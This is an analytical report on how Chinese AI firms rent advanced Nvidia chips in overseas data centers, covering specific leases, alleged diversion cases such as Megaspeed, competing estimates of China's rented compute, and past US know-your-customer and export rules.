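Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's 2025 revenue, or about $24 million of $33 million. If all the chips were running from July to December, ByteDance paid about $2.36 per chip-hour. At that rate, the rent would take a little over two years to cover the loan, not counting Nscale's electricity and interest costs. The lenders therefore probably expected ByteDance or a similar customer to keep renting for several years, though the lease's end date isn't public.

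In a lease of this kind, the Chinese firm's engineers copy their training data onto storage in the overseas data center. When training ends, they copy the model's weights back to China and can delete any data left on the storage. The data center operator's staff can see which machines are busy, but they do not need to look at the data.

Some developers have carried their data to overseas data centers by hand. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) describes, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, built models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to bring the models back to China. Text is easy to send over a network, but a petabyte of video would take more than nine days on a 10-gigabit line, and many data sets are larger.

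*Beyond the Matrix*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the engineers "smuggled" the drives. That word seems too strong, since the US controls at issue cover the chips, which stayed in Malaysia. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. The case remains unclear because the Chinese company's identity isn't public, but what the newspaper described looks like an ordinary rental, except that engineers carried the data in on drives.

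Nscale's Chinese business has since grown. On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, a figure that AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) attributes to unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes the individual deals. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips at an Nscale site in Indonesia. ByteDance has leases in Iceland as well as Norway. Nscale also discussed a deal with Alibaba but had not finalised it.

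The $3 billion is about ninety times Nscale's total revenue for 2025, so nearly all of it must be for computing that Nscale has not yet supplied. Nscale may never supply some of it, because the deals now face review under the new US rules.

### Leasing a cluster, renting by the hour and owning through a subsidiary

ByteDance has a long lease on a dedicated cluster in Norway. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a reprint of a Financial Times report from November 2025, describes such leases as typical, with Chinese companies usually renting space in overseas data centers that non-Chinese companies own and operate. The tenant gets the same closely connected machines every day, which a large training run needs, and the provider gets a contract it can use to seek bank financing. A deal this size also leaves evidence, such as loan documents,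 customs records and a provider whose revenue depends on one customer.

With ordinary cloud rental, the customer opens an account and pays by the hour for whatever chips are available. It can start the same afternoon and stop at any time. This works well for testing an idea, adjusting a finished model or handling a rush of users. It's much less suitable for a frontier training run, since a provider rarely has thousands of neighboring chips idle, and a run that loses part of its cluster midway has to stop and restart. Ordinary rental also helps customers who want to avoid attention, since a provider may know little more about a small customer than its email address and payment method.

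A Chinese company could also buy chips through a foreign subsidiary and put them in a rented building. No outside owner of the chips could then cut off its access, or be ordered to. This gives the company the most control of the three arrangements, and it is the only one for which US rules clearly required a licence before November 2026. Some companies seem to have tried it anyway, or at least US officials thought so. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials spent months examining whether firms were shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad through a loophole, before a memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban.

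Leasing chips can be hard to distinguish from owning them. For example, a new company in Singapore might buy $1 billion of chips because one Chinese customer has advanced the money and promised to rent all of them for as long as they last. The Singapore company would own the chips on paper, but the customer would have paid for them, would use all of them and would bear the loss if they turned out to be worthless. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that serving customers in China remotely is not necessarily illegal, but can be unlawful if a company does it on behalf of a Chinese company. Much of the argument over Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, is about that distinction.

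### Rentals that broke no rule

Alibaba and ByteDance are the largest known users of Southeast Asian data centers. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in November 2025 that both companies were training their latest language models there, and that offshore training had increased steadily since April, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 to China. The timing is some of the best evidence that export controls themselves push training offshore, although demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in those months. The Irish Times gives no chip counts or prices, but it quotes a Singapore-based data center operator who said of the business that "it's all legally compliant".

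ByteDance reportedly rents computing power in the region from companies including Aolani, the Malaysian firm mentioned earlier. Smaller firms rent there too. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips leased by INF Tech were in Indonesia. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought the hardware for about $100 million. The cluster is close in size and cost to the Norwegian one, which suggests that start-ups as well as giants can lease computing power on this scale.

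Tencent's deal in Japan was much larger. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using chips belonging to Datasection, a Japanese company, under a $1.2 billion contract for about 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 a chip, which over three years would be about $3 an hour, somewhat above the estimate for ByteDance in Norway. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the Datasection chips are equal to roughly 34,000 H100s. If they were all in one cluster and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they could finish the 3 × 10²⁵-operation example run in under a month, compared with almost six months for the Norwegian chips.

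By the autumn of 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was in talks with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It wanted the chips mainly for inference (running a finished model to answer users) but was also interested in training capacity. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, notes that American law still allowed such leases. Two weeks later BIS issued the remote-access rule, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

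### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot's earlier use of Nvidia chips is in dispute. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and said only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He said this broke US export rules. He published no evidence, and ChinaTechNews.com reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

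Kratsios's two accusations differ in law. Buying GB300 servers without a licence would break the rules wherever Moonshot put them. Using GB300s that belonged to a Thai company generally would not have broken them in July 2026, unless the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, or the Thai company was really acting for Moonshot. Kratsios was confident that Moonshot had used the chips, but his word "likely" shows that he was inferring what for. News coverage quickly dropped this caution. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, goes on to state that the company circumvented both American export controls and Chinese import controls.

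Kratsios also said that Moonshot built K3 by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, K3's quality is weak evidence of how many chips Moonshot had, because distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs to reach a given quality.

Other claims about Moonshot concern chips inside China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, summarises financing records that Bloomberg obtained. According to those records, Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers belonged to a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor and had bought them from a company that mainly sells liquor.

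Moonshot says the records are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked about the records, Moonshot's name disappeared from them. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether anyone had a US export licence for the chips. Nvidia and Super Micro, the American company that made the servers, said they did no business with the firms involved.

Whether or not Moonshot was the tenant, the price shows why Chinese companies go abroad. Bloomberg estimated that it was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. A developer that could legally rent the same chip in Malaysia or Norway at close to the world price had little reason to pay that much unless it needed the chips at home.

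### Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, according to Bloomberg (2026), and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Trade records showed that most of these came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions for supplying technology to China's military. Megaspeed put the chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China.

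On that description alone, Megaspeed might have been a lawful rental business with many Chinese customers. US investigators have been looking into whether it moved chips into China without a licence, and whether it's really a Chinese company despite being registered in Singapore. Crypto News Navigator, citing Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed imported billions of dollars' worth of chips that don't appear to match what is running in its known data centers. The discrepancy could mean that chips were diverted, or that they were in a warehouse or a building that reporters hadn't found.

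Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate. Singapore's police told Reuters they were already looking into suspected breaches of Singaporean law, Cherney reported.

By November 2026, reporters were examining who backed Megaspeed. *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) says The New York Times traced how Megaspeed had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which called the account "groundless". Reuters then reviewed internal Megaspeed records. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts the total at 13.3 billion US dollars in contracts for Nvidia hardware under US export controls, including transactions with an Alibaba subsidiary.

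The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people who said that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Huang months before the controls took effect in 2022. Huang later founded Megaspeed. The introduction wouldn't have violated controls that weren't yet in force, but if the account is right, at least one large buyer was already looking for a way around them.

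The published totals for this business measure different things. The $2 billion is the value of one subsidiary's purchases, and the $13.3 billion is the value of contracts. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reports that Alice Huang's rapport with Nvidia's chief executive helped ship at least $7.5 billion of chips. The same chip could be counted in all three totals, and perhaps twice in the contracts if Megaspeed bought it from one company and sold it to another. The totals therefore can't be meaningfully added together, and none of them is a count of chips inside China.

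The strongest sign of diversion came at the end of November, when Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If correct, the report shows that someone got controlled chips into China, but it doesn't by itself establish that Megaspeed ever owned them.

In a more straightforward smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that brokers helped divert Super Micro servers through a company in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies the company as a Bangkok firm important to Thailand's national AI effort, and reports that officials suspect billions of dollars' worth of servers went to China, with Alibaba among several end customers. This would be diversion rather than remote access, since the hardware would have crossed the border.

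Reporters have documented some of these cases much better than others, and only some involve an alleged crime. "Lawful" in the table means lawful under US export rules before the remote-access rule of November 2026.

| User and place | Chips | Reported value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | 2,304 B200s | About $24 million in 2025 | Lawful rental |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Southeast Asia | High-end Nvidia chips | No figure | Lawful rental |
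| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | About $100 million for the hardware | Lawful rental |
| Tencent, Japan | About 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | Lawful rental |
| Tencent, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | Part of Nscale's $3 billion | Planned rental, unclear under the new rule |
| Unnamed company, Malaysia | Advanced Nvidia chips | No figure | Unclear, probably lawful rental |
| Moonshot, Europe | 8,000 or more per cluster | No figure | Talks about a lawful rental |
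| Moonshot, Thailand | GB300s | No figure | Unclear; the White House alleges a breach |
| Moonshot, Qingyang | 32 B300 servers | $64.8 million | Unclear; Moonshot disputes the records |
| Megaspeed, Malaysia and Indonesia | Various Nvidia chips | $13.3 billion in contracts | Alleged diversion, under investigation |
| Alibaba and others, through Thailand | Super Micro servers | Billions of dollars | Alleged diversion |

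### Training abroad, serving at home

The Financial Times's sources said Chinese companies trained AI models on Nvidia chips abroad and increasingly used Chinese chips at home to answer users' questions. This makes sense because Nvidia's lead matters most in training, while a company can spread the work of answering users over many slower chips.

Some training still takes place in China. DeepSeek was training there because it had built up a large Nvidia cluster before the export bans and was working closely with Huawei. Chinese law also bars tech companies from moving private data out of the country, according to The Irish Times, so a company that customises a model on a Chinese bank's customer records, for example, has to do it in China. Some overseas chips also serve overseas customers. Alibaba and ByteDance both want a bigger share of the world's cloud business, and Moonshot wanted its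 European clusters mostly for inference.

Only a few of the named cases clearly involve training. The engineers with the hard drives were training models, and the Financial Times's sources said Alibaba and ByteDance were too. ByteDance's chips in Norway could have been used for training or to serve its many users in Europe.

The same cluster can also run both training and inference. A tenant that leases 8,000 chips for inference can switch them to a training run overnight if the connections between the chips are fast enough. A promise to use a cluster only for inference therefore gives little assurance unless somebody checks.

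### Records that would settle the disputed cases

The most useful evidence about Megaspeed would be a physical count of the servers. An inspector could compare the serial numbers in the import papers with those on the machines in Malaysia and Indonesia. Finding the missing machines in another building in Johor would undermine much of the case for diversion, while finding them in Shanghai would come close to proving it.

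To determine whether Megaspeed was acting for a Chinese company, investigators would need its bank records and its contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary, not just a count of its chips. These could show who advanced the money for the chips, whether Megaspeed was free to rent them to anyone else, and who would have lost money if they sat idle. Megaspeed would look much more independent if it had several customers and its own debts than if a single customer had paid for everything up front.

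The claim about Kimi K3 depends on what the Thai chips were used for. Large clusters run scheduling software that logs when each job starts and how many chips it uses. If the logs recorded thousands of chips working on one job for two months, that job was almost certainly training. Power records would also help, because training draws nearly constant power day and night, while a cluster that answers questions is usually busier when its users are awake. If Moonshot handed over the saved copies of K3's weights, an investigator could compare their dates with the job's.

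The people who hold the best records have the least reason to share them, and a tenant can delete its own logs when it leaves. Invoices are more likely to survive because a provider needs them for its accounts and its lenders. But an invoice for 2,304 chips for six months looks the same whether the tenant used them to train a model or to answer users' questions.

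## How much computing power is rented abroad and what it can train

Offshore rentals with a published chip count, including one that Tencent has only planned, total about 26,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 60,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of everything Chinese companies rent abroad range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, so most of each estimate is a guess about clusters whose size nobody has published. The real figure is probably between 600,000 and a little over a million, because estimates based on actual deals fall in that range.

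### ChinaTalk's count of chips

The most detailed count is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter. It covers all the AI chips that Chinese companies could use, including smuggled chips and chips in other countries. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a seventh of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

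| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million (90 percent confidence) |

Zakaria trusts the figure for legal purchases most, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Remote access is the largest part of the estimate and the least certain. Zakaria estimated it by listing the offshore clusters that appear in press reports and tender documents and giving each a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count is public. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with Oracle, the American cloud company. Zakaria also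 included a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined these ranges into one estimate by picking a random value from each, calculating the total, and repeating this many thousands of times. The median total was 1,026,000.

A simulation like this is only as good as its input ranges, and the multiplier for undiscovered clusters is close to pure judgment. Such results can also change quickly. In Zakaria's similar simulation of smuggling, news of a single case, the alleged Super Micro plot, raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

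The range for the total, however, is probably too wide. The four low figures add up to 1.75 million and the four high ones to 4.8 million, almost exactly the ends of the published range. China's total would be at either end only if all four guesses were badly wrong in the same direction.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents also understates China's capacity to serve its models. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their processors are slow. But their memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at answering users.

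### The same total from the demand side

A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, who had not seen Zakaria's number. Corvino asked how many chips China would need for the work its AI companies do, and also got 2.8 million.

Corvino estimated that China's inference for chatbots, business customers, video generation, surveillance and everything else would require 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips sit idle for part of the day when there is too little demand, so at 55 percent use China would need 431,000. For training, Corvino took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised that by half in case DeepSeek had understated it, and guessed how many runs of various sizes Chinese developers do in a year. The result was 298 million H100-hours, or 128,000 chips if they train for four months a year. Inference and training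 together would need about 558,000 chips.

Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since many are in transit, in reserve or in clusters that aren't ready yet. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million. Assuming 10 percent gives 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent gives 1.9 million.

The agreement between the two articles is weaker evidence than it looks. The 558,000 chips already include nearly 200,000 that are waiting for users and a training cluster that sits idle for eight months of the year, so dividing by 20 percent counts that idle time twice. About 271,000 chips are busy on average, and dividing that number by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half the published figure.

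The 20 percent is also a share of chips that China has bought, which leaves out rentals, so the demand-side estimate of 1.4 million should be compared with the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that Zakaria places inside China. The two are fairly close, given how rough the inputs are. But the demand-side estimate doesn't support the figure of a million for remote access, because it would be the same if Chinese companies rented nothing.

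### Everything for rent and everything reported

In May 2026, Cassia King tried to set limits instead in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). King started with the same 20 million H100-equivalents and removed chips that Chinese companies could not be renting. Removing sales to China and to companies with no cloud business left 16 million. Removing the computing power that cloud companies set aside for American frontier developers left 11 million, and sorting through Epoch AI's leftover category of smaller buyers reduced that to about 9 million.

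The 9 million figure is the total available to customers worldwide. China could be using all of it only if every other business that rents AI chips, apart from the American frontier developers, were using none. The figure is mainly useful for showing that supply wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting far more than they seem to.

King's lower figure of 670,000, which IAPS also uses, comes from press reports of particular rentals. King thinks the real number is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. The figure could be too low because reporters miss deals, or too high for a given date because the press can report a lease long before the chips are running, as it did with most of Nscale's Chinese leases.

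ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of an Institute for Progress report, gives an October 2026 forecast of where rentals were heading before the remote-access rule. China's remote access would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and its total computing power from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so part of that growth was already under contract.

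The rule has made the forecast doubtful. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, has found $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since November 19, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the $80,000 a chip of Tencent's deal in Japan, that would be about 157,000 B200s, or 360,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough because the contracts probably differ in length and some of the customers may not be Chinese.

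### Adding the estimates without counting chips twice

Some published totals differ only because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100-equivalents. Its count includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips, rented computing power, or chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers, whose products ChinaTalk puts at about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

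The Chinese government reported 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, about what an H100 does at 16 bits, so this would be 1.6 million H100s, or half as many if officials were counting 8-bit operations. By the end of June 2026, the official figure had reached 2,185 exaflops, or 2.2 million H100s at 16 bits, as ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports. Estimates made a few months apart can therefore differ a lot and both be right.

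Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI collected public allegations covering about 282,000, discounted them because some may be false, and scaled them up on the assumption that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of all diversion. This method gave a median of 530,000. A second estimate, based on how many chips China's black-market dealers sell, had a median of 700,000.

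SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each H100 needs twice its own 700 watts, to cover the rest of the server and the cooling, that is equivalent to just over a million H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Blackwells drawing the same total power would provide more computing power.

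Adding Epoch AI's smuggling figure to ChinaTalk's remote-access figure could count some chips twice. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, equivalent to 111,000 H100s, as possible smuggling. They make up about two-fifths of the total in its list of allegations. But if they are at an undisclosed site in Johor, running jobs for a Chinese company, they are rentals, and ChinaTalk's multiplier for undiscovered clusters might already include them.

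Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would count smuggled chips twice, because ChinaTalk's figure already includes an allowance for smuggling. Comparisons between countries can also count chips twice. Epoch AI counts a chip that Oracle rents to ByteDance among American holdings because Oracle owns it. Adding that chip to China's total without subtracting it from America's overstates the world's supply.

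Choosing one estimate for each kind of chip avoids most of this. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of about a million for owned chips, 200,000 for the smaller Chinese makers, 660,000 for smuggling and King's 670,000 for rentals gives about 2.5 million. Using ChinaTalk's rental figure instead raises the total to about 2.9 million. Depending on which rental figure is used, rentals would make up between a quarter and slightly more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

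This share is not the same as leakage, since Chinese companies would have rented some of those chips without any export control.

### What the known leases could train

INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia has about 2,300 Blackwell chips. If they are B200s, each can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. In a 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation, the cluster would perform

2,300 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

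Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan, if they are all in one cluster, would perform about 1.05 × 10²⁶.

Developers of leading models rarely publish comparable figures for training compute. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta disclosed 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶.

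| | 2,300 Blackwells | 15,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 5,200 | 34,000 |
| Operations in 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |
| Time to match DeepSeek V3 | 22 days | 3 to 4 days |
| Time to match Llama 3.1 405B | 7 months | 33 days |
| Time to match Grok 4 | Over 7 years | 14 months |

Tan's claim that the smaller cluster is far too small to train a new frontier model holds up well if "frontier" means the largest runs of 2025 or later. No reasonable change to the assumptions would make the cluster big enough. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed, but the run would still take almost four years.

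Even 2,300 chips could do four training runs the size of DeepSeek V3's in 90 days, and V3 was one of the best open models in the world when it came out. If DeepSeek used 50% more computing power than it reported, the chips could still do almost three.

The number of operations used in training also predicts a model's quality less well than it used to. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews. The institute cites distillation as one of the main reasons, so a small cluster may get a start-up closer to the frontier than the table suggests.

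Tencent's leased cluster in Japan is too slow to repeat Grok 4's training in a useful time. But its 34,000 H100-equivalents, running nonstop for a year, would supply 298 million H100-hours, the same as Corvino's estimate for all the training in China. One lease seems unlikely to cover the whole country's needs, so Corvino's estimate is probably too low, because it is scaled up from a model DeepSeek trained in 2024.

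In about two months, a cluster of 100,000 B200s could do as much computation as went into training Grok 4. No published lease is that large, so the size of ByteDance's cluster in Johor matters. If it has close to 100,000 chips, it adds more to what China can train than dozens of leases like INF Tech's.

### Users, scattered clusters and shortages

All of these conversions apply only if the tenant uses the chips for training. By Corvino's figures, more than three-quarters of the chips China needs are for inference. The share is probably lower for chips rented abroad, since the Financial Times's sources described companies training abroad and serving users at home, but nobody has published a breakdown between training and inference for even one large lease.

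ChinaTalk goes further and doubts that Chinese companies can use offshore computing power for large-scale training at all, because of signal delay. That reason is weak, since such a short delay hardly matters in training. Alibaba and ByteDance were also reportedly training their latest models this way. A commenter on the article made the same point about delay and suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

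A better reason for doubt is that the chips may be scattered across many sites. A million H100-equivalents at one site could train a single model far beyond Grok 4, but the same number could also be split into nearly 200 clusters the size of INF Tech's, each able to train only a few models like DeepSeek V3. Scattered chips are still useful for generating training text and for the many small experiments that come before a large run, because these jobs need little communication with one another. A developer with one big cluster and many scattered ones is therefore better off than the size of its largest cluster suggests.

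Chinese developers also say they don't have enough chips. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Kyle Chan named access to large-scale computing power as one of the constraints on China's AI industry. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot nearly reached its server capacity and stopped taking new subscribers while it added more servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

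Complaints like these should be partly discounted. Moonshot ran short of computing power because its model was popular, which happens to American companies too. Corvino suspects that Chinese labs understate how much computing power they use, because doing so makes them look efficient and attracts less attention from export-control officials.

Prices and companies' behaviour are better evidence. In early November, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million and that overseas rentals and export-compliant cards were both running short. A few days later, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad. The story relied on three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).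 The companies also feared a new American law, so they may have been rushing more out of worry about next year than because of a shortage that week.

China's own hardware hasn't closed its computing gap with the West. Blablová and Rahman (*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, July 2025) argued that Chinese chips were improving but still faced major bottlenecks. More than a year later, according to Cottier (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026), Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

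The shortage is hard to reconcile with Corvino's assumption that four-fifths of China's chips are idle. If that were right, companies would be paying black-market prices while millions of chips sat unused. Perhaps the idle chips are old or Chinese-made and unsuitable for large training runs, or perhaps they aren't idle. Reports of half-empty Chinese data centers are common, but *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls the assumption that they are empty "lazy". It also found that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

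### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful figure would be the number of chips in Johor that ByteDance uses each month. It is the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate, and Oracle and ByteDance both know the figure. Nvidia has cataloged Megaspeed's servers once, so it could presumably do the same for other large buyers in the region.

Cloud companies could remove much of the remaining guesswork by reporting how many chip-hours they sell to customers with Chinese parent companies. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their computing power goes to such customers, and none would say. Smaller neoclouds may be harder to survey because there are so many, and Zakaria considers them the least understood part of the market.

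By August 2026 a US agency had begun mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). A list of tenants and chip counts would help establish how much computing power these companies rent, but it would not show how much of that power goes into training new models.

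## What know-your-customer and diffusion rules did before November 2026

By August 2026, BIS staff were listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely. In January 2024, the US government had proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models, which might have given BIS some of that information already. But BIS never finalised that rule and never enforced the much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule that followed a year later. The rules that did apply to Chinese companies' use of chips abroad before November 2026 were narrow, and none stopped ordinary commercial rentals.

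| Measure | Who had to act | Threshold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-identification order, January 2021 | The Commerce Department | None | Led to the 2024 proposal |
| Headquarters rule, October 2023, and memo, May 2026 | Anyone supplying chips to a company with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Any controlled AI chip | In force |
| Know-your-customer proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers and their resellers | Any foreign account; the figure for training runs left open | Never finalised |
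| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip exporters and data center owners worldwide | Limits in TPP; models above 10²⁶ operations | Never enforced |
| Training guidance, May 2025 | Chip suppliers and cloud companies | Knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | In force |
| H200 licence conditions, January 2026 | Exporters and Chinese buyers | Any chip sold under the policy | In force |
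| Remote Access Security Act | BIS, which would gain new authority | Left to BIS | Passed the House, not the Senate |

### The cloud-identification order and the 2024 proposal

Donald Trump signed the first cloud-identification order on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It was aimed at hackers, who could rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators identified them. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules making US providers of infrastructure as a service verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's order of October 2023 added AI to the policy by calling for reports on foreign customers who train large models. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, it also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, which rent capacity from an American provider and rent it on to others.

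The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one draft rule. A provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses it connected from. If the customer was foreign, the provider would also have had to verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25 percent of it or exercised "substantial control". The rule set no minimum size and would have covered even free trials.

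BIS left the threshold for reporting training runs to be set later. Biden's order had used 10²⁶ operations as a stopgap, about three times the example run on 10,000 H100s. Above the threshold, the provider would have had to tell the department that the training run existed and who the customer was, but would not have had to stop the run. The department could separately have restricted accounts from a country or person linked to repeated cyberattacks, but training a model for a Chinese company was not grounds for a restriction.

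The draft also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, after companies argued that covering them would exceed the 2021 order. Nscale is British, Datasection Japanese, Aolani Malaysian and Indosat Indonesian, so the rule would have missed their Chinese tenants unless these companies were reselling an American provider's service. It might have covered ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, depending on which Oracle company supplied the service.

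BIS had asked for comments in 2021 and received 21. Most commenters expected substantial costs. Some thought skilled attackers would get past identity checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to providers headquartered outside the United States. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order still authorized the identity checks, but BIS never issued a final rule requiring them.

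### What researchers proposed instead

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a more selective know-your-customer scheme for AI, an idea they borrowed from banking. It would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover frontier developers and almost no one else. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also saw the scheme as a more precise export control, since a government could limit a foreign customer's use of computing power, or suspend its access, without banning chip sales.

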